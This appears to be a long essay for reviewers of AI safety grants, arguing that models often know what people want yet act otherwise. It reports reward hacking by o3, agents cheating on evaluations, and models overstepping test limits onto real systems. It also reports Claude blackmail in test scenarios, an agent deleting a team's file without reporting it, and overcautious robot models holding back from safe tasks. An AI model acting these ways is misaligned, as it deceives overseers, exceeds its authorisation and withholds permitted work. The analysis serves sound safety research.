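The best evidence about what a system knew comes from Anthropic's study of incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. A reviewer classifying the incidents that day would have attributed them to a fact the models lacked and a fault outside the models.

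Anthropic then ran experiments on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the computer outputs it had seen, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated such evidence as real in its written reasoning only about 1 percent of the time. It could recognize the signs, but it mostly explained them away or ignored them.

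The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one decision point, the model then said its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went on to act outside its test environment in about 45 percent, the same as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet did make the model abandon its original route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

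By September, Anthropic had concluded that the behavior was misaligned, because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and took reckless actions to finish their task. Claude Mythos 5 therefore belongs mainly under "went ahead anyway". Teaching it to recognize a real computer system would have done little, since it could already recognize one. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning in its tests, which suggests spending the money on that training instead.

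Claude Opus 4.7, another model in the same set of incidents, needs a different label because it was missing a fact and was also reckless not to check. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. The outside fault applies to all the incidents, as Anthropic believes none would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

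The diagnosis changed between July and September, which is a good reason for reviewers to treat early accounts of an accident cautiously. Most applicants will cite news stories, which are rarely based on experiments like these.

### Testing whether a robot notices hazards

A household robot still in development has no accidents to sort by cause, so its makers have to test it on hazards instead. A single failure rate isn't enough, because the same failure can have different causes. A robot that puts a metal bowl in the microwave may lack the information that this is dangerous, or it may identify the danger when asked but fail to take it into account while making lunch.

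Anthropic's method of showing a model the same evidence separately would work here too. In a hypothetical test, a robot gets ordinary tasks in 100 hazardous scenes and acts dangerously in 40. The testers then show it pictures of those 40 scenes and ask what could go wrong. It names the hazard in 30 and misses it in 10. When the testers repeat the tasks from the 30 scenes where it named the hazard, this time mentioning the hazard in the instructions, the robot acts safely in 18 and dangerously in 12.

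In the 10 scenes where the robot couldn't name the hazard, it either lacked a fact or failed to see something. In the 18 that a reminder fixed, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. A simple routine that makes the robot look for hazards before it acts might fix many of these. In the last 12, the robot seems to have weighed the hazard wrongly or gone ahead anyway, and better hazard recognition wouldn't help. An applicant who reported only the total of 40 failures would make the case for teaching robots about hazards look four times as strong as it is.

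A reminder may also lose its effect as a task goes on. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of its task, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier. Hazard tests should therefore include long tasks, with the warning at the beginning and the danger near the end. They should also include harmless versions of the same scenes, because otherwise a robot that refuses to do anything would get a perfect score.

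Failure to notice hazards may cause a larger share of accidents for robots than for coding agents. In the tests described earlier, leading models still missed a lot in pictures that people understand easily, and a robot can't avoid a pan handle it hasn't seen. A proposal aimed at this problem should include separate results for whether a model notices a hazard and whether it acts on what it notices, preferably for a current model.

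### How many accidents a proposal can claim

Suppose applicants list 40 accidents as evidence that AI needs more common sense. A reviewer sorts them by main cause and finds 6 missing facts, 10 wrong weights, 9 cases where the system went ahead anyway and 15 outside faults. If the project would prevent half of the accidents caused by missing facts, it would prevent 3 of the 40, or 7.5 percent. If it would also prevent half of those caused by wrong weights, the total rises to 8, or 20 percent. (Both figures assume that people go on using the systems as much as before and for the same jobs.)

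Applicants could object that the list omits accidents that common sense has already prevented. That is true, and there may be a great many, but a new grant can only prevent accidents that still happen. They could also argue that common sense is a useful backup when something else fails. For example, an agent with too much access might notice that deleting a live database is a terrible idea and refuse. That seems right, so some of the 15 outside faults could be added to the total. But the reviewer should first ask how much it would cost to add a confirmation step.

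## Checking whether understanding intentions makes a system follow them

Many proposals claim that common sense will both reduce accidents and make a system better aligned, because the system will know what people mean and will therefore do it. Reviewers should check separately whether the system knows what people mean and whether it does what they mean, since either can be true without the other.

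The household robot that has to clear a table with a half-finished jigsaw on it may correctly predict that the owner wants to finish the jigsaw and would be furious if it were put away. But if the robot's only goal is an empty table, it puts the jigsaw away anyway, just as the robot with no penalty for breakage pulled the cloth.

Aristotle similarly distinguished intellectual virtues, such as understanding, from moral virtues, such as generosity. He called skill at finding the means to any goal "cleverness", and thought it amounted to practical wisdom only in someone whose goals were good. Commonsense training mostly improves the intellectual virtues. An agent that knows what people expect can use that knowledge to be considerate or to fool them. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that smarter agents are better at deception.

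### Would a clever machine know better?

People argued about this long before any machine could follow an ordinary request. A favorite example was a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such scenarios incoherent. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that nobody could stop would have to be extremely intelligent.
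2. An AI that intelligent would know that its own reasoning and design can contain mistakes.
3. If its programmers objected that they never meant a dopamine drip, it would see the objection as strong evidence of a mistake.
4. It would therefore drop the plan, because carrying on would contradict what it knows about its own fallibility.

In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people and ends up filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that an AI smart enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument. Yann LeCun focuses more on the designers, who he thinks wouldn't be foolish enough to give such a powerful machine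 a crude goal and no safeguards.

The last step is contested. An AI can agree that its programmers made a mistake and have no reason to correct it, because its goal isn't a belief about what they wanted, so knowing that they wanted something else doesn't contradict it. Similarly, people know that a taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors find calories, but knowing this doesn't stop them from eating cake.

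In response, Loosemore proposes adding code that checks the AI's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also considered this, and worried that an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore reasonably asks why an AI that has to check with people first would rewire them before asking. A rule requiring honest consent in advance would prevent this if the designers got the rule right, but the protection would then come from the rule rather than from intelligence alone.

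Loosemore also blames the scary scenarios on one type of design, a logical machine that pursues an explicit goal. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints act together, so that context shapes the system's goals as well as its beliefs. Today's language models are closer to that design than to the logical machines he criticized, and they understand context well, so they are a reasonable test of his optimism.

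### Would it care?

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. What a system knows and what it pursues are separate, so improving its knowledge doesn't automatically change its goals.
2. Designers can specify only an approximation of what they want, and they have to do this before the system is clever enough to help them.
3. As the system becomes more capable, it finds more ways to satisfy the approximation that its designers would hate.
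4. By then it may understand exactly what they wanted, but nothing in its goals makes it act on that understanding.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the trouble with approximations. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever future its user specifies. As a precaution, the user specifies a future in which nobody presses a "regret button". The device meets this condition by dropping a burning beam on the user, who was reaching for the button. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

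The Outcome Pump shows how hard it is to specify a wish, but because it doesn't understand anything, it isn't evidence of what a machine that understood the wish would do. Russell's robot is more relevant because it could know that its owner wants to be able to switch it off.

The second step looks weaker now than it did then. Language models gain a good grasp of ordinary wishes from text before companies train them to be helpful, so developers don't have to write down everything people want. They can show the model examples of good behavior and rely on it to work out what the examples have in common. Some people conclude that the old worry was mistaken, since current models mostly do what their users mean. Defenders of the worry reply that they always expected machines to understand, and doubted only that they would care. Both sides can explain good behavior when it is also the easiest way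 for a model to finish its task, so cases where behaving badly would be easier are more informative.

### Necessary, but is it still missing?

Supporters of commonsense research can reasonably reply that developers can't train a system to respect a distinction it can't make. If the robot can't tell a half-finished jigsaw from a pile of rubbish, rewarding it for leaving jigsaws alone will teach it something else, perhaps to leave cardboard on tables. Understanding people's intentions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for following them reliably.

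The benefit of improving a system's understanding depends on how much it already understands. Suppose a robot recognizes an owner's unstated wish in 30 percent of cases and respects it in 60 percent of those. It then knowingly does the right thing in 18 percent of cases (0.30 × 0.60). Raising recognition to 90 percent would triple this to 54 percent. From there, perfect recognition would add only 6 percentage points, whereas getting the robot to respect 90 percent of the wishes it recognizes, instead of 60 percent, would add 27.

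Raghavan and Schneier (2026) argue in *AIs as Modern Genies* that AI has not yet learned to grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. One of their examples is an agent that got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. The measure is a good idea, but the example is weak evidence that AI lacks this understanding, because an agent that can work out how to cancel strangers' reservations could probably also tell you that the strangers would mind.

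Tests can also fail to separate understanding an intention from following it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) examines whether agents respect what users leave unsaid. When an agent passes a draft scenario, a language model is told to make a minimal change so that the agent fails next time, for example by adding a hidden constraint that the agent can discover only by looking. The agent could then fail because it missed the constraint or because it found the constraint and ignored it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

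For robots, understanding may well still be the main obstacle, since leading models miss so much in pictures. Researchers have looked more directly at what agents that work with text and code understand when they break the rules.

### Models that cheat and know it

The most direct evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A lack of understanding could plausibly explain older cases. An AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners didn't understand what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have understood how its designers wanted it to play.

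In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports asking OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

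On another task, METR also added one of several instructions to o3's prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores and could have cheated too, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

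An early version of o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of METR's tasks, so the examples come from the tasks where the problem was worst. On some tasks, the model consistently answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted. A model that gives the right answer when asked also may not have considered the question while it was working. Still, an applicant can't attribute the cheating to a lack of knowledge, since a simple question was enough to bring that knowledge out.

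Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are less clear-cut. AISI gave five models hacking exercises with explicit limits, and all five sometimes tried to go beyond them. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that some of them may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. If so, better understanding might help, but the models may also just have been making excuses. In other runs, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

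AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods matter a lot. If greater understanding reliably led to better behavior, the more capable models should have cheated less.

In *CheatBench*, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents assignments in which any sensible person would expect honest work, such as a job interview, and left an opportunity to cheat within reach. They deliberately didn't list what was forbidden, so the agents had to rely on common sense. Nine agents cheated at overall rates from 11 percent (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78 percent (Grok 4.7). On matched tasks, earlier models cheated less than recent ones even when they found the opportunity.

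In one case, a manager had supposedly asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein as a test of its abilities. After the checking software had rejected seven designs, the model went looking for a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look because using the colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities, then immediately opened the file. Teaching it why people object to plagiarism would not have helped, because it had already given the reason itself.

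The same agents cheated at very different rates on different kinds of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of board games but in all the office assignments. GPT-6 Sol also cheated in all the office assignments, but in none of the software engineering tasks. Neither model is likely to understand honesty in one setting but not the other, though either may misjudge what a particular assignment permits.

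That kind of misjudgment happens. In the chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced an instruction to beat the best chess algorithms with one about showing chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. The original wording could reasonably suggest that outside help was allowed. Telling agents to do their own work also reduced cheating in many cases but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder than without it.

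The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each version. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

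GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Agents get many chances to cheat, so even the lowest rate adds up. At 0.8 percent, an agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice in a five-day week.

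Gray Swan says models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they did the task, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That would explain why models that can all describe honest work behave so differently. But the cheating rates don't prove it, because the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. It is therefore hard to tell from the ranking alone whether the low rates come from good training or good understanding. To separate the two, Gray Swan would also have to report whether each model recognized the behavior as cheating.

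### When teaching the reasons worked

Supporters can point to experiments at Anthropic in which richer explanations changed a model's behavior. The company had tested Claude models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or advance their goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

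Ignorance doesn't explain this very well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model acknowledged that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then decided that its assigned goal mattered more. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. Sonnet 4 had the same knowledge under every name, so something else must have changed its behavior. They suspect that it was partly playing the sort of AI it had read about in science fiction.

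The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured each copy's average rate of misbehavior across the three types of situation.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar refusals with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
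| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Surprisingly, training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations that closely resembled the test. In the advice examples, a person has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, whereas in the test Claude has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader check of its behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved more often than later models did.

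An applicant could fairly cite this as evidence that teaching a system why an action is wrong works better than training it on what to do. It is less clear that the model gained any understanding of other people's intentions. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no additional training. The dilemmas were the same, so reading about difficult human situations wasn't enough. The improvement depended on answers that consistently applied a particular set of values.

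An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes closer to comparing knowledge with behavior. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but models that remembered it better also tended to blackmail less. The experiment doesn't show whether knowledge alone reduced blackmail, because the same documents taught the facts and presented the behavior as Claude's own. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had learned Claude's intended values more thoroughly than they had adopted them.

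How far such training carries over is still uncertain. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript in simulated workplaces. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. That limits how much the blackmail results can reassure a reviewer, since much of the cheating may come from such rewards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes break an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning.

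### What to ask for before accepting an alignment claim

A proposal that claims an alignment benefit should show that the system's behavior changes while its knowledge stays the same. Applicants can adapt the earlier hazard test by asking a fresh copy of the system what the user would want and comparing its answer with what the system does. Answers alone aren't enough, and neither is a high score on a test such as the ETHICS benchmark, where models judge written descriptions of behavior.

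In an invented example, a robot gets 200 household tasks in which respecting the owner's unstated wishes takes extra time. Two projects try to improve the robot.

| Result (invented) | Before | Project A | Project B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks where the robot can name the wish | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Wishes it respects among those | 72 (60%) | 108 (60%) | 102 (85%) |
| Wishes it respects by luck in the other tasks | 16 | 4 | 16 |
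| Total respected | 88 (44%) | 112 (56%) | 118 (59%) |

Only Project B has evidence of an alignment benefit, even though the two projects have similar totals. Project A taught the robot to recognize more of its owners' wishes, but the robot is as likely as before to ignore a wish it recognizes. Project B did not improve recognition, but the robot now acts much more often on the wishes it recognizes. Project A may still prevent accidents, and its applicants can use the evidence from the previous check to argue this.

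The comparison should use the same 120 tasks before and after, because the wishes Project A's robot has just learned to recognize may be harder or easier to respect than the others. It also needs tasks where the robot gains something by ignoring the wish, because a robot with no reason to move the jigsaw will leave it alone whatever its goals are. As with hazard tests, applicants should make sure a robot can't score well by doing nothing.

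Some of the tasks should look nothing like the training, because in Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a near-perfect score on familiar situations hid worse behavior elsewhere. The tasks should also leave the wish unstated, since a reminder in the prompt can make an agent look better than it would be in ordinary use.

Evaluators should check for violations with a method the developers didn't train against. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. If the developers trained against the same method, a drop from 40 violations to 10 could mean that the robot follows its owner's wishes more often, or that it has started putting the jigsaw away when nobody is looking.

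## Measuring whether the safety gain is separate from general ability

If a robot finishes more jobs after a project and also breaks less, like robot C in the earlier example, reviewers can use two measurements to tell whether it became safer in particular or just better at everything. The first is whether more capable models automatically score higher on the safety test. The second is a record of everything that changes when the applicants' method is applied to a single model.

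### From test scores to a correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed the standard version of the first measurement. They were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capabilities as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a set of models the same standard tests of capability. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, which covered mathematics, medicine, logic and everyday knowledge among other things.
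2. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its total on that combination, Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *z*ⱼ is its rescaled score on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the test's weight.
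4. Give the same models the safety test, scored so that higher means safer, and compute the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

The third step works because models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others. Among the chat models, a single component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in scores.

The result of the fourth step is the capabilities correlation. It is a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. When there are no ties, the formula is

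ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety tests, where rank 1 is the best.

| Capability rank | Rank on test 1 | *d*² | Rank on test 2 | *d*² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
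| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | 2 | | 26 |

For test 1, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, so a developer could expect a better score just from building a more capable model. For test 2, it is 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3, so the more capable models did slightly worse.

Five models are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few to support much of a conclusion, because random safety ranks would give a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time.

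### Common sense is part of the yardstick

Four of the 12 capability tests measure common sense. PIQA covers everyday physical situations, HellaSwag what is likely to come next, Winogrande what a pronoun refers to, and COPA causes and effects. Scores on these tests feed directly into the capabilities score, so an applicant who promises to raise them is promising a capability gain.

This result probably doesn't just reflect which tests Ren and colleagues chose. The four commonsense tests each correlated with the overall score at between 85 and 89 percent (they report correlations as percentages, so 0.9 is 90 percent). A competition mathematics test correlated at only 61.5 percent, even though it also counted toward the score. Scores on the capability tests were also fairly well correlated with one another, so leaving out the commonsense tests probably wouldn't have changed the ranking of the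 models much.

### The figures for 2024 models

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. They treat correlations below 40 percent as low. Some of their results for chat models are below. Newer models have long since overtaken all of the models listed.

| Safety test | What it measures | Capabilities correlation |
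|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| ETHICS, commonsense part only | Everyday moral judgments | 69.3% |
| SafetyBench | Knowledge of safety, in multiple-choice questions | 71.7% |
| RuLES, basic | Following stated rules | 41.6% |
| RuLES, red team | Following them when a user tries to trick the model | 16.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text adventure games | −49.9% |
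| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Models' scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated with their general capabilities about as strongly as students' scores on one college entrance exam correlate with their scores on another. A company could have raised its ETHICS score by training a bigger model and then advertised the result as progress in machine ethics.

The negative figures also count as "low" under the 40 percent rule, but unlike a correlation near zero, they show that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A funder has a stronger reason to support work on a problem like that, because ordinary progress may make it worse.

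Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to rise with general capability, while scores on tests of how models behave tended not to. This fits the earlier evidence that models can know what people want and do something else. But they warn against assuming that every test of behavior is separate from capability, because their measurements often contradicted arguments about which tests would be separate.

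Whether a safety measure is separate from general ability can depend on the scoring rule. One way to test a model's safety is to check whether its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, had a 95.5 percent correlation with the models' accuracy, while calibration error on the same questions had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score depends on how many answers a model gets right as well as on how well its confidence matches its accuracy, which explains the difference. A reviewer should therefore ask how strongly the exact score that applicants plan to report correlates with accuracy.

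### Later checks and hazard tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a broader study of 53 models and 56 tests, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't limited to the models Ren and colleagues used.

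They also found that tests in the same format tend to rank models similarly, whatever the tests are supposed to measure. Format predicted the correlations between tests better than subject did. A multiple-choice hazard test might therefore seem closely related to general capabilities partly because many capability tests are also multiple choice.

None of this work covers household robots, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a related task. In a test called R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behavior was unsafe, much as a separate checker would. Across 20 models, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The share of harmless records they correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. More knowledgeable models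 seem to be better at spotting danger but not much better at avoiding false alarms.

R-Judge's headline score doesn't show this. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues compared.

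For robots, most of the evidence comes from comparing larger and smaller models. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports that larger models are better at recognizing household hazards. In *EMBGuard* (2026), accuracy at identifying hazards rose from 6.6 to 23.4 percent when the model's size doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters. Two sizes of one model can't establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the *SafetyALFRED* finding.

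*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A model sees a scene and an instruction and has to choose the right kind of response, such as going ahead, refusing, asking or taking precautions. It also has to identify the risk and propose a workable next step. On single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 got everything right 56.1 percent of the time, and the big commercial models generally did better than the smaller open ones.

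However, the middle-sized of three related Qwen models scored 37.3 percent, while the largest scored 24.1 percent. The middle-sized model proceeded in about 65 percent of the cases that called for some intervention. The largest rarely did that, but it held back or added restrictions in 83 percent of the cases where it could safely have proceeded. The ranking therefore depended both on what the models understood and on how Cui and colleagues mixed dangerous and harmless tasks.

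Tests of agents that operate phones separate ability from safety most clearly. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight agents in 684 risky situations. In one, the user has asked for a song, and the screen shows a subscription page that requires payment before the download. The agent can stop and ask, pay without permission, or tap somewhere irrelevant. An irrelevant tap costs the user nothing, but it isn't evidence of good judgment.

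The agents' general ability had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with how often they took any relevant action in these situations, but only 0.239 with how often they chose the safe action when they did. Eight agents is a small sample. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B had identical scores for general ability, but Kimi chose safely in 60 percent of the cases where it took a relevant action and MAI-UI in 38 percent.

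An agent called AutoGLM avoided harm in 90.5 percent of the situations, but it took the safe action in only 19 percent. In the other harmless cases, it did nothing relevant. Tang and colleagues point out that this harmlessness may disappear once an agent gets better at using the phone. Applicants who count only a robot's accidents could likewise mistake inability for safety, because a robot that can't find the table may never break a glass.

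### Applying the method to one fixed model

A correlation describes a test, but most applicants propose a method, such as a new kind of training. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on a safety score and then its effect on scores that reflect general capabilities. The comparison should start from one fixed model, so that switching to a better one can't improve the results.

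They illustrate this with image classifiers and anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at anomaly detection. A method that improved both along this trend made the classifier no safer than it would have become by default. Other methods improved anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, which made them differential progress.

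The size of the differential gain is roughly

Δ*S* − *b*Δ*G*

where Δ*S* is the change in the safety score, Δ*G* is the change in the general score, and *b* is how much safety usually rises with each point of general improvement. In an invented example, two teams start from the same robot. Among similar robots that nobody has trained specially for safety, each extra percentage point of jobs finished goes with 0.8 points more hazards handled safely.

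| Result (invented) | Before | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous scenes handled safely | 50% | 68% | 70% |
| Ordinary jobs finished | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| Safety gain | | 18 points | 20 points |
| Gain expected from general improvement | | 1.6 points | 16 points |
| Gain left over | | 16.4 points | 4 points |

Method Y produces the safer robot, so a household would probably choose it. But a safety funder would mostly have paid for a robot that finishes more jobs. If the teams tested only 200 hazardous scenes, the remaining 4 points could easily be due to chance.

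The 0.8 is the least reliable number in this calculation, because applicants would have to estimate it from whatever robots they can find. A better approach, which doesn't require estimating a trend, is to train another copy of the same robot on an equal amount of ordinary household data, with the same computing power. If that copy handles 66 percent of the hazardous scenes safely, Method Y's own contribution is 4 points.

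In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. On tasks with a single image, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 20.8 to 44.6 percent for the smaller model and from 37.3 to 52.2 percent for the larger one. Both models also improved on tasks that follow a robot through several steps.

However, the training made both models too cautious. In tasks with several steps, when the robot could safely have carried on, the smaller model did something else in 10.5 percent of cases before training and 71.9 percent afterward. The larger model went from 47.4 percent to the same 71.9 percent. Both models also became too quick to hand problems to a person when they could have recovered by themselves. Some of the safety gain therefore came from stopping more often, which a test made up entirely of dangerous scenes wouldn't have revealed.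 A reviewer would also want to know how many ordinary jobs each model could finish before and after training.

Ren and colleagues doubt that the fixed-model rule is enough. They cite research on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures, where early work used scores that adjusted for ordinary accuracy but later work moved toward scores that didn't. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it by any means, including by using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures with the adjustment built in, such as calibration error.

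This objection is weaker for a grant, because the funder can make a fixed-model comparison a condition of payment, but stronger when the grant produces a new hazard test that other people will use long after the grant ends. Applicants who want to build a test should therefore report its capabilities correlation, and those who want to train a robot should report a before-and-after comparison.

### What a correlation can't settle

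A safety property can be important even if it closely tracks general capabilities. If a robot can't see that a pan handle is sticking out over the edge of a stove, a child standing underneath is in the same danger whatever the correlation. Ren and colleagues argue that more capable models will probably fix such problems anyway, so safety researchers should give priority to the problems that will remain. They don't expect greater capability to fix everything, since in their data more capable models had far more knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.

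A low correlation with general ability doesn't make a test good either. A hazard test that assigned scores at random would be worthless, but its correlation would be near zero. A test that precisely measures the wrong thing could also have a low correlation.

Reviewers should be particularly careful with correlations from a handful of models. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

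For a funder, the main limit of a correlation across models is that it doesn't predict what one grant would do. Models differ in size, data, training and developer all at once, whereas a grant might change only one of these. For example, after its safety training, the smaller Qwen model scored higher on the single-image tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more capable in general but scored 40.8 percent. So even if hazard recognition usually improves with scale, researchers can also improve it directly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, similarly concludes that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

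### Gains that come too late

Supporters can argue that although hazard recognition will improve as models get bigger, it won't improve soon enough. Robots already in people's homes may have to run on small, fast models. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models suited to running on-device generally understood physical safety less well than larger ones. It also found that extra training on safety data could make a model score higher than every leading model of the time on tests of safety understanding. A robot owner might therefore wait years for an improvement that targeted training could provide much earlier.

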